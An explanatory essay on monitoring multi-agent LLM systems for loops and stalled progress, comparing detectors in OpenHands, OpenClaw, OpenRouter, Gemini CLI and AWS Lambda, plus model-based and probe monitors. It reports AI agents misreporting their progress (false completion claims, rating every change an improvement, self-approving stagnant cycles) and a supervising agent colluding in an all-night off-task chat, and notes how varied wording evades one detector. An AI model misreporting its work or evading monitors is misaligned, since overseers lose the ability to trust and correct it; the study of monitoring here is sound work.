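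Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree on common identities for agents and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, with each organisation signing its own agents' records. With matching identities and request numbers, someone could piece together the circle from the three logs. Reid and colleagues rightly add that a signature proves only that the organisation has committed itself to the record, not that the action happened.

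### Twenty tasks that every agent could see

Agents can coordinate badly even when they can all see an accurate task list. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming tasks in a shared repository. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers varied how many of the tasks had to be done in sequence (2, 10 or 16) and ran each combination five times. At the start of each round, every agent received a list with the status and owner of every task. In one experiment a program assigned the tasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own and could message each other about it.

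| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time of the slowest agent per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was therefore slower than a single agent. Its agents sent more messages, especially in larger teams, and spent more rounds communicating without completing any task. They also overwrote each other's files. The task list was accurate at the start of a round, but the agents then all acted at once. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents correctly saw that the same task was free, and all three claimed it.

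Self-organising teams handled *stragglers*, agents that take much longer than the others, better because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. The last row of the table shows the gap between the slowest agent's time in a round and the average. With tasks assigned in advance, the median gap was 1.73 seconds when most tasks were independent and 3.91 seconds when more of them had to be done in sequence.

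Waiting agents also used tokens, because the software called every agent in every round, even those with nothing to do. When most tasks had to be done in sequence, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, for a speedup of only 1.13. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. One agent kept announcing that it was idle and congratulating a colleague on each finished task. In a Claude run, an agent called Dev3 sent the same message, beginning "Still blocked on task-5 (Dev3)", in 13 consecutive rounds. The message appears to name Dev3 as the task's owner, so either the agent was waiting for itself or the paper names the wrong sender.

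The task list would help an overseer tell these two cases apart. In the Gemini run, the colleague kept completing tasks, so the repeated messages were wasteful but the team was making progress. If Dev3 did own task 5, a program could have discovered that Dev3 was waiting for itself by comparing the task list with the sender's name, without a model reading any contexts.

The study can't show how often teams get stuck, because Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that reached the limit on rounds and repeated them up to twice. Only self-organising teams reached the limit, and they required 91 retries for 675 planned runs. The excluded runs are the ones most likely to contain a livelock, so the figures probably overstate how well self-organising teams performed. The comparison is also weak evidence about orchestrators that are themselves language models, since an ordinary program had assigned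 all the tasks before the run began.

### What it costs to keep agents from using old data

An agent can also act on an outdated view when it writes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the wrong day. The paper compares two ways to prevent this. Locking requires an agent to lock the data before reading it. *Snapshot isolation*, which doesn't use markers, lets agents work without locks, but the software rejects a write if the data the agent read has since changed.

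The main comparison covered 1,800 sessions on three kinds of work, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation caused no detectable increase in average token use, but a more sensitive comparison, which matched GPT-4o sessions by random seed, found an increase of about 8% on one kind of work. Locking increased token use on a three-agent support task by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude, but by little or nothing on the other two kinds of work. In a later GPT-4o test with simulated conflicts, locking increased token use on the same support task by only about 6%, so the larger increases may depend heavily on how conflicts arise.

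Some of the low costs are misleading. When an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session. That was cheap because the work was lost. A separate test with GPT-4o mini, in which agents redid rejected work, gives a better idea of the price of snapshot isolation:

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × (share of attempts rejected).

If the software rejects one attempt in ten, the agents use about 11% more tokens. If it rejects half, they use about 54% more.

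These figures measure the overhead of preventing outdated writes, so neither 8% nor 62% should be quoted as the overhead of monitoring. Recording a snapshot doesn't make any agent redo its work, and none of the figures includes a model that reads the agents' contexts. But the software must already track which version of the data each agent read to decide whether to reject a write, and an overseer can use those records with little extra work. A rising share of rejected writes would show that agents are interfering with each other and redoing work. It would not reveal the argument over variable names, because the coder and the reviewer take turns and each always reads the latest draft.

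## Rules that count repeated actions: OpenHands and OpenClaw

To catch the argument over variable names, an overseer needs a detector that compares the agents' actions from one round to the next. The simplest kind counts repeated actions. The idea comes from *deterministic* systems, where the current state determines everything that happens next, so a single repeated state proves a loop.

### Cycles without progress

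Some loops should run indefinitely, such as a coding agent taking a task, finishing it and taking the next one. Gerard Holzmann's program Spin is a *model checker*, which explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. To separate useful loops from useless ones, it relies on the system's designer to label the states that count as progress. The *progress* page of Spin's manual gives as typical examples a sequence number going up and a receiver accepting valid data. Any run that never ends must keep returning to a labelled state. Spin reports a cycle with no labelled state, called a *non-progress cycle*, as an error.

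Here is a small model of the coder and the reviewer, in which only state 4 counts as progress:

1. The coder has a task. State 2 follows.
2. The reviewer has a draft with long variable names. State 4 follows if the reviewer approves, and state 3 if not.
3. The reviewer has a draft with short variable names. State 4 follows if the reviewer approves, and state 2 if not.
4. The coder merges the approved draft. State 1 follows.

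The cycle 1 → 2 → 4 → 1 is ordinary work, while 2 → 3 → 2 is the livelock. A run can repeat the livelock cycle forever without approval, so it is false that the reviewer in this model always approves eventually. No one could prove from the log of a real argument that approval will never come.

*Protocol Validation*, a chapter of Holzmann's 1991 book on computer protocols, explains how to find such cycles. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another branch. If it reaches a state that is already on its current path, it has found a cycle. To find only cycles without progress, Holzmann adds a switch to the model that can flip once, at any moment. Before the flip, the search can pass through any state but reports no cycles. After the flip, it turns back at every progress state, so any cycle it completes is a non-progress cycle. If the search turned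 back at progress states from the start, it would miss cycles that the system can reach only after making some progress. In the example, the switch can flip in state 2, after which the search moves to 3, returns to 2 and reports the livelock. The switch gives every state two versions, so the search can take twice the time and memory. If it covers the whole model and reports nothing, the model has no non-progress cycles.

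A cycle that Spin reports is possible but may be very unlikely. If the model lets the reviewer reject any draft, Spin will find the livelock even if real reviewers nearly always approve. Sending the dispute to a person for a final decision after the third complaint would remove the cycle.

### What detectors compare instead of states

A running agent rarely returns to the same full state, because the program adds every call and result to its history. Each time the agent repeats a failing search, for example, the history gains another failure. Even a repeated state would not prove a loop, because the model samples its output, so the agent's next action could differ.

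Detectors therefore compare a reduced record of each step, usually the tool's name, arguments and result. The file *doom loop*, part of an agent on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and a hash of the result. It puts the arguments into a standard form before hashing them, because models can write the same arguments in different ways. When it finds a loop, it adds a corrective message to the agent's context.

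Comparing such records takes no model calls and almost no computing time. The records come from the program that runs the tools, so the detector doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. But a repeated record is even weaker evidence of a loop than a repeated state.

### Five patterns in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default and can stop a run automatically. It checks the history since the last user message for five patterns:

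- The same action produces the same result four times.
- The same action produces an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two different pairs of action and result alternate, with a threshold of six.
- The history repeatedly exceeds the model's limit.

The documentation gives the alternation threshold as six cycles, but in a mid-2025 copy of the OpenHands code it is six steps, so the detector fires after three cycles. That copy also requires the three messages to be identical, with no tool result between them. The last pattern requires the program to have shortened the history ten times. A comment in the code describes these as consecutive, but the code requires only two of them to be back to back, so a long, healthy session could meet the condition.

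The detector ignores event IDs and timing data when it compares actions, but it includes the agent's "thought", the text the agent writes before a call. This is an odd choice, because the wording of the thought doesn't affect what the command does. An agent that runs the same command four times would avoid the first pattern if it wrote "Let me check again" before one call and "Checking once more" before another.

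### OpenClaw's thresholds

OpenClaw, the program behind Ash and Flux, waits much longer before acting. Its documentation page *Tool-loop detection* gives the defaults as of July 2026. The software keeps the last 30 tool calls and looks for repeated calls, alternation between two calls, and *polling*, or repeatedly checking whether something has finished. It warns at a count of 10 and blocks at 20, and a general breaker covering all the detectors acts at 30. It also blocks calls to a nonexistent tool after 10 attempts.

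OpenClaw warns about an ordinary repeated call if the tool and arguments are the same, but blocks it only if the results are identical too. This is sensible because a false alarm does more damage if it blocks a call than if it only triggers a warning.

OpenClaw ignores some details when it checks whether two results are identical. For commands, it compares the status, the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), whether the command timed out, and the output. It ignores the duration, process number, session and working directory. For messages, it removes the message ID and the time from the result before comparing. According to the documentation, this keeps one "sent" result from looking identical to another. That seems backwards, because removing the details that differ makes results look more alike. Removing them should help catch an agent that keeps sending the same message,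 since each copy gets a new ID.

OpenClaw also counts repeats separately for each run where it can, so that a scheduled job doesn't start with counts from earlier runs. But an agent that sends one needless email in every scheduled run would never reach a count of two.

All of these detectors are off by default. An older version of the documentation, preserved in OpenSkyNet's *Tool-loop detection*, advises users to turn them on only where needed, because strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls. The current version recommends them for smaller models and says flagship models rarely need them. The two reasons support each other, because a larger share of alarms are false when real loops are rarer.

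One check, the *post-compaction guard*, runs even when the main switch is off. When an agent's history exceeds the model's limit, OpenClaw shortens it and tries again. The shortened history may no longer show what the agent has already tried, so this is when the agent comes closest to returning to an earlier state. If the next three calls all have the same tool, arguments and result, OpenClaw ends the run. False alarms seem unlikely because the condition is so narrow, though three quick status checks could cause one.

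The guard stays on if the user has never set the main switch, but explicitly setting the switch to "false" turns off the guard too. The default settings listed in the documentation include this "false", so anyone who copies them disables the guard. The documentation also says that users of flagship models can leave the switch at "false" and still benefit from the guard, which is true only if they haven't set the switch explicitly.

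### Responding in stages

OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to models from many companies, offers a wider range of responses to repeated calls. According to OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, its loop detection is off by default. Once a user turns it on, it records a repeated call when the count reaches 2, refuses to run the call at 3 and ends the run at 6. Users can also add a message telling the agent that it is repeating itself, or run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back. When a call is refused, the agent gets an error explaining why, which gives it new information to act on. OpenRouter warns against refusing calls without ever ending the run, because a model could keep retrying the refused call.

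Repeats can be recorded early, because a record does no harm if the repeat was legitimate. Reminders are nearly as harmless. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a detector that inserts a reminder after five consecutive calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments. The detector was part of the fixed set-up in every condition, so the experiments don't measure whether the reminder helps.

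By default, OpenRouter refuses a call when its count reaches 3, which looks too low for programming. OpenRouter compares only the inputs of two calls, and using other tools in between doesn't reset the count. Suppose the coder has a "run tests" tool that takes no inputs, and runs it after every correction. Twelve tests fail the first time and five the second. The third run brings the count to 3, so OpenRouter refuses it, even though the coder is making progress.

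### Twelve minutes of "still running"

Suppose the coder starts a long test in the background and asks for its status once a minute, always with the same words and the same arguments. The answer is "running, no output" twelve times. On the thirteenth check, the test has passed. With default thresholds, and with the detectors switched on, the rules would respond as follows:

| Check | OpenHands | OpenClaw | OpenRouter |
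|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | Records the repeat |
| 3 | – | – | Refuses the call |
| 4 | Reports a loop | – | Refuses the call |
| 5 | – | – | Refuses the call |
| 6 | – | – | Ends the run |
| 10 | – | Warns | – |
| 13 | – | Lets the coder see the result | – |

Only OpenClaw lets the coder finish. For the OpenHands column, we assume that the run stops at the first report, and for the OpenRouter column, we assume that the coder keeps trying.

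Sometimes the status tool itself is broken. In a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding program Antigravity describes background commands that had finished and whose output was visible on the screen, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING" and no output. The agent kept checking until the user cancelled it. On such a run, OpenHands and OpenRouter would have been right to intervene early, while OpenClaw would have allowed nineteen useless checks before blocking the twentieth.

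The healthy run and the broken one produce identical records for the first twelve checks, so no threshold can distinguish them during that time. OpenRouter lets authors exempt their tools from counting, and gives a status check as its example. The exemption prevents the false alarm but leaves the broken tool undetected. It would be better to use other evidence, such as whether the operating system shows the test still running. A tool that pauses the agent until the test ends would avoid the repeated checks altogether, though it would need a time limit in case it failed to detect that the test had ended.

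### Correct answers stopped as loops

The code editor Cursor has a detector that looks for repetition in a model's text. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user describes asking for an explanation of the move from IPv4 to IPv6, the older and newer systems of internet addresses, with the IPv6 address 2001:db8::1 written out in binary. The address has 128 binary digits, including 98 consecutive zeros. Cursor stopped the answer partway through the zeros and reported that the model was stuck in a repeating pattern.

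Cursor's support agreed that this looked like a false positive and suggested putting the digits in a code block or splitting them into groups of eight. The user reproduced the error with three models and found that the code block prevented it. Whether the error occurred therefore depended on how the model formatted the zeros, not on whether they were correct. A model that was really stuck on zeros could have produced the same text up to that point, but a detector given the expected length of 128 digits could have held off until a 129th appeared.

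Agents can also repeat actions for legitimate reasons. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defined repetitive action as the same tool call, with the same arguments, in three or more consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples. The paper takes this to mean that the agent was stuck, but its example is an agent that entered "HEAD NORTH" three times. In a game where each command moves the player one square, that could be the shortest route. The definition doesn't consider whether the calls returned the same result, so the 12.4% figure may overstate how often the model was in a loop.

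### Loops that never repeat exactly

Rules that count repeated actions can also miss loops in which the actions vary. In *Cursor AI Agent Gets Stuck in Diagnostic Loop Instead of Completing Tasks*, a user describes asking the agent to publish a project on GitHub when the login was incomplete. The agent kept scanning files, rereading its settings, searching folders and starting background commands, but never published anything. Like the IPv6 report, this is one user's experience, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

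Even a strict rotation of such actions can escape detection. OpenHands looks for one repeated step or two alternating ones, so it misses a rotation of three. With four calls in rotation, each appears at most eight times among the 30 that OpenClaw keeps, below the warning level of 10. OpenRouter would catch a rotation of four different tools, because calls to other tools don't interrupt its count. But changing a tool's inputs does, so an agent that alternates between two web searches would escape OpenRouter but not OpenHands.

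*CocoaBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use computers, divides infinite loops into two types. In *repetition*, the agent issues the same action despite getting the same error. In *exhaustion*, it keeps adjusting details such as the scroll position or window size, although its whole approach cannot work. In one example, Claude Code tried to extract the numbers from an image of a puzzle and never produced an answer. Rules that require identical arguments detect only repetition.

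The coder and the reviewer can also loop without repeating themselves exactly. Suppose the coder names a variable "n", then changes it to "num", "count" and "cnt" after successive complaints. Every patch has different arguments and every complaint quotes a different name, so none of the detectors above finds a repeated call. Each agent's history also contains only half of the exchange. If the program delivers the reviewer's complaints to the coder as user messages, OpenHands restarts its count after each one. The coder could then submit the same patch once per round without reaching a count of four.

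### How much detail to discard

An overseer could combine the two histories and compare the drafts themselves, as Tsvetkova and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. This would catch the original dispute, in which the coder alternates between the same long and short names, but not the sequence from "n" to "cnt". To catch that sequence too, the detector could replace every variable name with a placeholder before comparing. All the drafts would then look identical, but so would those of a coder whose approved task is to rename variables throughout a program.

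The same problem arises with tool calls. An agent reading a long file page by page calls the same tool with a different starting point each time, and an agent scrolling aimlessly also changes only the position. The detector in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* ends a streak whenever an argument changes, so it doesn't interrupt the file reading but misses the aimless scrolling. Ignoring the position would let it detect the scrolling, but it would then interrupt legitimate reading too.

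This trade-off follows from how such rules work. Let f be the record that a detector keeps of each action, and let g be a less detailed record made from f. Two actions with the same f also have the same g, so a streak of five under f is at least a streak of five under g. A detector that uses g therefore flags every run that one using f would flag, and it may flag others, some correctly and some falsely.

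The developers of OpenHands have repeatedly had to decide which differences between results to ignore. In 2024, a participant in the code discussion *Fix/update controller is_stuck()* suggested ignoring the ID attached to each command's result, since a new ID each time would make identical results look different and hide the loop. The mid-2025 code treated two results as the same if the command and exit code matched, whatever the output. An agent that checked a build four times in a row and saw "41%", "42%", "43%" and "44%" would have set off a false alarm. According to the current documentation, OpenHands compares the content of results, which fixes this case. But if a command prints the time along with an unchanged error, every result now looks new.

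No single way of comparing calls suits every tool, so OpenRouter lets each tool's author decide what counts as the same call. For a web search, the author can choose to ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces. For a command, the author can count two calls as the same only if they run in the same folder. This works for differences that the author can foresee, such as timestamps. But someone has to choose a rule for every tool, and a rule that suits one task may be wrong for another, as with the coder who has to rename variables.

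A detector can also measure similarity instead of requiring an exact match. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flagged "stagnant reasoning" when an agent's consecutive thoughts had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. For two sets of words A and B, this is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together. "I will shorten the variable names in the parser" and "I will lengthen the variable names in the parser" share seven words out of nine, for a similarity of 78%. The measure would treat these opposite plans as the same thought. That happens to be useful in the argument over variable names, but it would also flag a coder who had noticed a mistake and was correcting it. By contrast, "I will shorten the variable names in the parser" and "Next, abbreviate every identifier" describe nearly the same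 plan and have a similarity of zero.

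## Asking a model whether the work is progressing

Two agents can stop making progress without repeating a sentence, and a person who reads their messages will usually notice. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a case from the second phase of an experiment in which an agent named Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports in a shared chat channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find the two had chatted all night and moved on from business to "eternal transcendence".

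In two of the messages that Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius replies with an "ultimate final confirmation". A rule that flags identical messages would miss this exchange, and so would one that flags word overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, above a threshold of 75%. Of the 17 different words and numbers in Cash's message, 16 reappear in the reply, but the reply is so much longer that the similarity is only 16/54, or 30%.

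An overseer has to understand what the messages are about to recognise the problem. The number of messages since the last human one would have risen all night, but it would also rise during a productive night's work. Sales figures would not have helped much either, because an office shop sells little at night.

Cash was supposed to be a kind of overseer, but it kept the conversation going. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Copies of Claude also seem prone to this kind of drift. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls setting up many open-ended conversations between them, nearly all of which moved from philosophy to gratitude to something like spiritual bliss. A monitor that reads the messages without joining the conversation is less likely to drift with it. Anthropic eventually dealt with the all-night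 chats by giving more forceful instructions, which is a good remedy once someone knows what to forbid.

### Reading the text or the activations

The two main kinds of progress monitor are a second language model and a *probe*. The second model reads the transcript and answers a question such as "Is this agent stuck?" A probe is a small classifier that reads the agent's *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces each token. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers don't have when a company offers its model only over the internet.

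Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proposes a cheaper way to compare texts by meaning, for a writer and a critic who revise a draft together. A program turns each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine distance between successive drafts a and b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The loop stops when the distance has stayed small for several drafts and the measured quality has stopped improving. This should catch the coder who renames a variable from "n" to "num" to "count" to "cnt", since those drafts mean nearly the same thing. The quality condition is necessary because a real improvement, such as fixing one wrong digit, can also leave the embedding almost unchanged. Someone still has to decide how to measure quality.

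### A small test of both monitors

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a second model and a probe as monitors for an agent that used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The agent took six steps on each task. After every second step, the monitoring model (also Gemma) read the last three steps and labelled the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it detected a problem, it wrote brief advice, which the software added to the agent's context.

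The probe used the activations from layer 28 of the model's 42 layers. The software averaged them over the last ten tokens to get a list φ of 2,560 numbers, and computed

P(degraded) = σ(w · φ + b),

where w and b are fitted to examples and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Above 0.55, the agent received advice.

Khan and Khan report an AUROC of 0.84 for their best probe, which means it scored a degraded step higher than a healthy one 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the labels came from the monitoring model, which may have been wrong, so the figure measures how well the probe imitated that model. They also had only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded, and chose the best of four layers on the same data. When they collected new examples for their main experiment, only 3 of 32 were degraded, too few to calculate an AUROC.

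In the main experiment, the agent did each of six tasks three times with each monitor and three times without one. The table shows each monitor's effect on the quality of the agent's work as Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | Expected problem | Second model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
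| Consciousness | Drifting | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a start-up | Drifting | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | None | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | None | +0.77 | +0.73 |

With three runs in each group, the standard error of d is at least 0.8, so all the figures except +2.04 are within about one standard error of zero. Gemma also graded its own work. In some runs, the scores were as good as or better than those without a monitor even though the monitor never intervened, so those differences presumably come from chance or from the grading.

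Khan and Khan recommend monitors for tasks prone to looping or drifting and advise against them for structured tasks, but their results don't support this advice. They report that the second model had an average effect of +0.37 on the looping tasks and −0.29 on the structured ones, but the figures in their table average −0.06 and −0.03. In an earlier test on the liar paradox, the second model cut the word overlap between successive steps by 52%, but across the six tasks it had almost no average effect on repetition.

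The second model took up about 11% of the running time, and the probe added no measurable time. It is still unclear whether either can reliably detect a loop, because nobody checked their alarms against human judgement. Khan and Khan also say that agents degrade on up to 30% of hard tasks, but the reference they cite has a placeholder instead of a paper number, so this figure is unsuitable as a base rate.

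### False alarms in Gemini CLI

In everyday use, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, checks for loops with a simple rule and a second model. The rule catches identical tool calls. In long runs, the model periodically reads the recent turns and judges whether the agent is stuck. This model kept mistaking batch work, such as adding a header to many files, for a loop.

*fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026), written by one of the developers, traced much of the problem to missing information. The checking model had never seen the user's request, so it couldn't tell that the user had asked for the same edit in every file. It had no instruction to compare the arguments of tool calls, so work on twenty different files looked like twenty repetitions. Its instructions also used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times", and made an exception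 for gradual progress only when the edits were to a single file.

Since March 2026, the model has received the original request along with instructions to compare file names, line numbers and content. The instructions also list batch edits, repeated builds and debugging that makes progress as legitimate. The developers moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and raised the minimum interval between checks from five turns to seven. At the minimum interval, a 100-turn run now has 9 checks instead of 15. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a healthy run would fall from 26% to 17%. But a loop that begins immediately and varies its calls can now run for 40 turns before the first check.

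The changes to the instructions seem right, because a person would also need to know what the user had asked for to judge whether the work is progressing. But SandyTao520 gives no false alarm rates before or after the changes. The two new tests confirm only that the user's request, if there is one, reaches the checking model. Loops also remained a problem, since the release notes of Gemini CLI (2026) list another fix for infinite loops in late July.

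### What agents report about their own progress

Asking the agent whether it is making progress would be cheaper than adding a monitor. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* tests how accurate the answers are in simulated customer service for a telephone company. Agents had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: needs information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or completed. The researchers worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and checking its state. The table shows how often four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, gave the right label.

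| Model | Acted but not finished | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

For the two newest models, these figures ignore extra formatting that the strict scoring would have rejected. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong but readable mid-task labels named a stage the agent had already left. An overseer relying on these labels would think nothing had happened yet and might stop an agent that was making progress.

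GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake. Its labels were perfect during the work but poor at the end, possibly because it was being cautious. Excluding tasks that ended in a transfer to a human, it never reported completion at the 42 checkpoints where the fault was fixed but the customer hadn't yet said so. Such caution is reasonable with a customer, but it would make a finished task look stalled.

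In a separate test of nine models, the researchers removed the tool needed for the last step and said another system was responsible for that step. The task was as unfinished as before, but the share of checkpoints at which agents falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. An agent could defend that answer by saying its own part was done. In a group, though, two agents could each leave the last step to the other and both report completion.

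The software around an agent can make a similar mistake even when the agent makes no false report. Like the frameworks mentioned earlier, the version of OpenHands that the researchers examined in August 2026 ends a run when the agent replies without a tool call. It records the run as "finished", meaning that the task is complete, although it has a separate status for stuck runs. In a further test with eight models, where any reply without a tool call handed control back, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent replied with text when it should have acted. An overseer should therefore never measure progress by the number of finished runs without checking what they produced.

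### Asking the agent, a judge or the world

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether an agent's work was progress. The agent tried to increase signups on a website with simulated visitors. In each cycle it changed the site, and the change stayed only if an evaluator accepted it. The evaluator was the agent's own report, a stronger model, or the number of signups. The stronger model saw the whole site, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but not the signups. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, starting from about 33 signups.

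| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, so its reports didn't show whether the work was progressing. In one run it raised signups from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then lowered them to 91 with three more changes, including the addition of a customer's testimonial. The stronger model did better but was often misled by changes that sounded sensible. For example, it accepted a new banner and a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23 because they made the page larger.

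The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Measured signups score perfectly by definition, because they are used both to accept changes and to judge whether those changes are improvements. Park and Choi stress that 44% of the changes the stronger model accepted were harmful, but that is 4 out of 9. Even if the cycles were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The rate also depends on the simulation, which includes only four features of the site. If the simulated visitors had liked testimonials, the stronger model would have made fewer mistakes. Park and Choi also don't name the models.

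Their control task is more persuasive. The site had to meet five visible requirements, such as having a field for an email address. The stronger model accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were useless. This suggests that a capable judge can recognise progress when it can see the evidence but otherwise has to guess.

Park and Choi began the work after seeing a similar problem at an unnamed web service, where an agent loop ran for six weeks. The loop judged its own cycles by whether they produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated while visits and signups stayed flat or at zero. Some of its analyses identified the stagnation, but it counted those as progress too. After the operators began using a separate checker to judge it on results, the loop switched from analysing to releasing changes. One case can't show that the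 checker caused the switch, but an overseer should expect a loop that grades its own analysis to approve it.

### Tests, tickets and work that pays off late

Outside evidence can also mislead. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, signups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. Park and Choi count the rejection as an error, although many website owners would agree with the model.

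The number of tickets closed is an even weaker measure. When the reviewer opens two new tickets for every fix, the coder will have closed 1,023 tickets after ten rounds, but 1,024 will be open. An overseer who also tracks open tickets will see the escalation. The number of passed tests is harder to inflate if the agent can't edit the tests, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

Once these measures are set up, a program can count tickets or run tests without any model calls, so most of the effort goes into writing good tests and protecting the results from the agent. Park and Choi put their simulated visitors on a separate network and confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't reach them. A judge needs less preparation but costs money at every check. If it reads 5,000 tokens every ten turns from turn 40 onwards, at $10 per million tokens, monitoring a 100-turn run costs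 35 cents, plus the cost of the judge's answers. This is a small expense for a valuable task, but many times the cost of counting tickets.

Neither kind of measure works well for exploration that produces results late. Suppose the coder has 40 of 50 tests passing and starts to reorganise the program. The number of passing tests drops to 12 for two hours, then rises to 50. A rule that stops the run after an hour without a new high would end the reorganisation halfway through, and an evaluator that accepts only immediate improvements would undo the first step. A judge that reads the coder's plan might let the work continue, but it could just as easily approve a well-written plan that will never work.

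Park and Choi suggest insisting on results only after the outside measure has been flat for some time, which leaves room to explore first. The overseer could also ask the coder to say in advance when the tests should pass again. If the coder says three hours, the drop to 12 is a cause for alarm only if the tests haven't recovered by then. The coder could keep asking for more time, so the overseer should record each extension and have a judge or a person read the work before granting a second one.

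## Counting the steps a message has taken: AWS Lambda

A judge can mistake a well-written plan for progress, and a rule that looks for repeated actions misses loops whose actions vary. A *hop counter* avoids both problems because it counts how many times programs or agents have passed a message on, regardless of what the message contains. The count travels with the message, and when it reaches a fixed limit, whichever program is holding the message stops it. The coder who renames a variable from "n" to "num" to "count" to "cnt" never submits the same patch twice, but every draft still raises the count.

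Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses such a counter in Lambda. Lambda runs a customer's short program, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. These functions needn't involve a language model, but they can trigger each other in a loop, as agents can.

### An order that goes back into the wrong queue

Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, give the example of a function that takes orders from one queue, processes them and should put the results in a second queue. Because of a wrong setting, it puts them back in the first. The detector then works as follows:

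1. A new order arrives in the first queue, and Lambda runs the function.
2. The function sends its result to the same queue. AWS's software library attaches a *lineage* record to the message, which identifies the function and gives a count of 1.
3. The message triggers the function again. The function treats it as a new order and sends out another result, now with a count of 2.
4. After the function has run about 16 times, Lambda refuses the next run and returns an error.
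5. The queue offers the message again, as it does after any failure, and Lambda refuses again. Once the attempts exceed a limit set by the customer, the queue moves the message to a *dead-letter queue*, if there is one, where someone can examine it.

The loop therefore wastes about 15 runs per order instead of an unlimited number. That is a small loss if the function only reformats the order, but if the function charges a credit card, the buyer may pay 16 times.

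Lambda doesn't count retries after an error, so a message that fails repeatedly won't look like a loop. However, it can stop healthy messages that arrive in the same batch as a looping one, because it uses the highest count in the batch. If a queue delivers ten messages together and one has passed the limit, Lambda refuses all ten.

According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the detector is free and on by default. The email telling the owner about a stopped loop can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. The loop has already stopped by then, so the delay matters less than it would if the detector only gave warnings. Owners who want to know sooner can set an alarm on the number of refused runs, which Lambda reports immediately.

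### What the detector covers

AWS introduced the detector in 2023. At first it tracked only messages sent through two Amazon messaging services, SQS and SNS, and direct calls between functions. AWS later extended it to the file storage service S3 and part of EventBridge, which routes events between services. On 31 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the detector now covered all its commercial regions.

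Lambda still does not detect loops that pass through the database service DynamoDB. It also does not detect loops in which a function uses an outdated version of AWS's library, which doesn't update the count. For such cases, AWS recommends alarms on sudden increases in the number of runs or in spending.

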